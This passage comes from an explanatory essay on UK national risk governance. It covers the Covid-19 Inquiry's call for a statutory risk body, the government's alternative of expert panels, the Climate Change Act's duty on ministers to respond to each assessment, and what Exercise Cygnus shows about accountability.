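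Independent reviewers have less reason to protect a department's reputation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a permanent body created by law. The government refused and proposed expert panels instead, each with a chair from outside government. The panels are to examine the most serious risks in turn, and the government has promised to publish their recommendations and its replies, apart from anything secret. They could do much of the same work, but ministers can postpone them more easily than a body created by Parliament, and the panels have already missed their planned start in April 2026.

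A law can also require a government to respond to its risk assessment. About 29 European countries told the Commission that they were legally required to review their assessments, but a government can do that and still do nothing about the risks. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 goes further by requiring ministers to give Parliament a programme for dealing with the risks in each climate assessment. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on the Act, has repeatedly judged these programmes inadequate. The duty hasn't guaranteed good policy, but it has given the committee specific plans to criticise.

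The Inquiry proposed something similar for national emergencies. Each government in the UK would report to its legislature at least every three years on which recommendations it had accepted, when it would carry them out, and what it would cost to accept a risk rather than reduce it. The UK government regards this recommendation as closed because it makes an annual statement to Parliament. The Inquiry reviewed the 2023 statement and the progress report published with it, and found no deadlines and no comparison of costs.

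Cygnus is a useful test of these remedies. A central unit already existed, but it lost its staff. A chief risk officer might have objected, but ministers could have ignored the objection in private. If the law had required ministers to publish a list of the 22 lessons, with a name and a date beside each, the missed deadline would have been public in 2018, and an independent reviewer could have checked which lessons were complete. Such a duty could easily produce more paperwork, which the Inquiry blamed for part of the failure, but a two-page list would still have been harder to ignore than a board that had stopped meeting.
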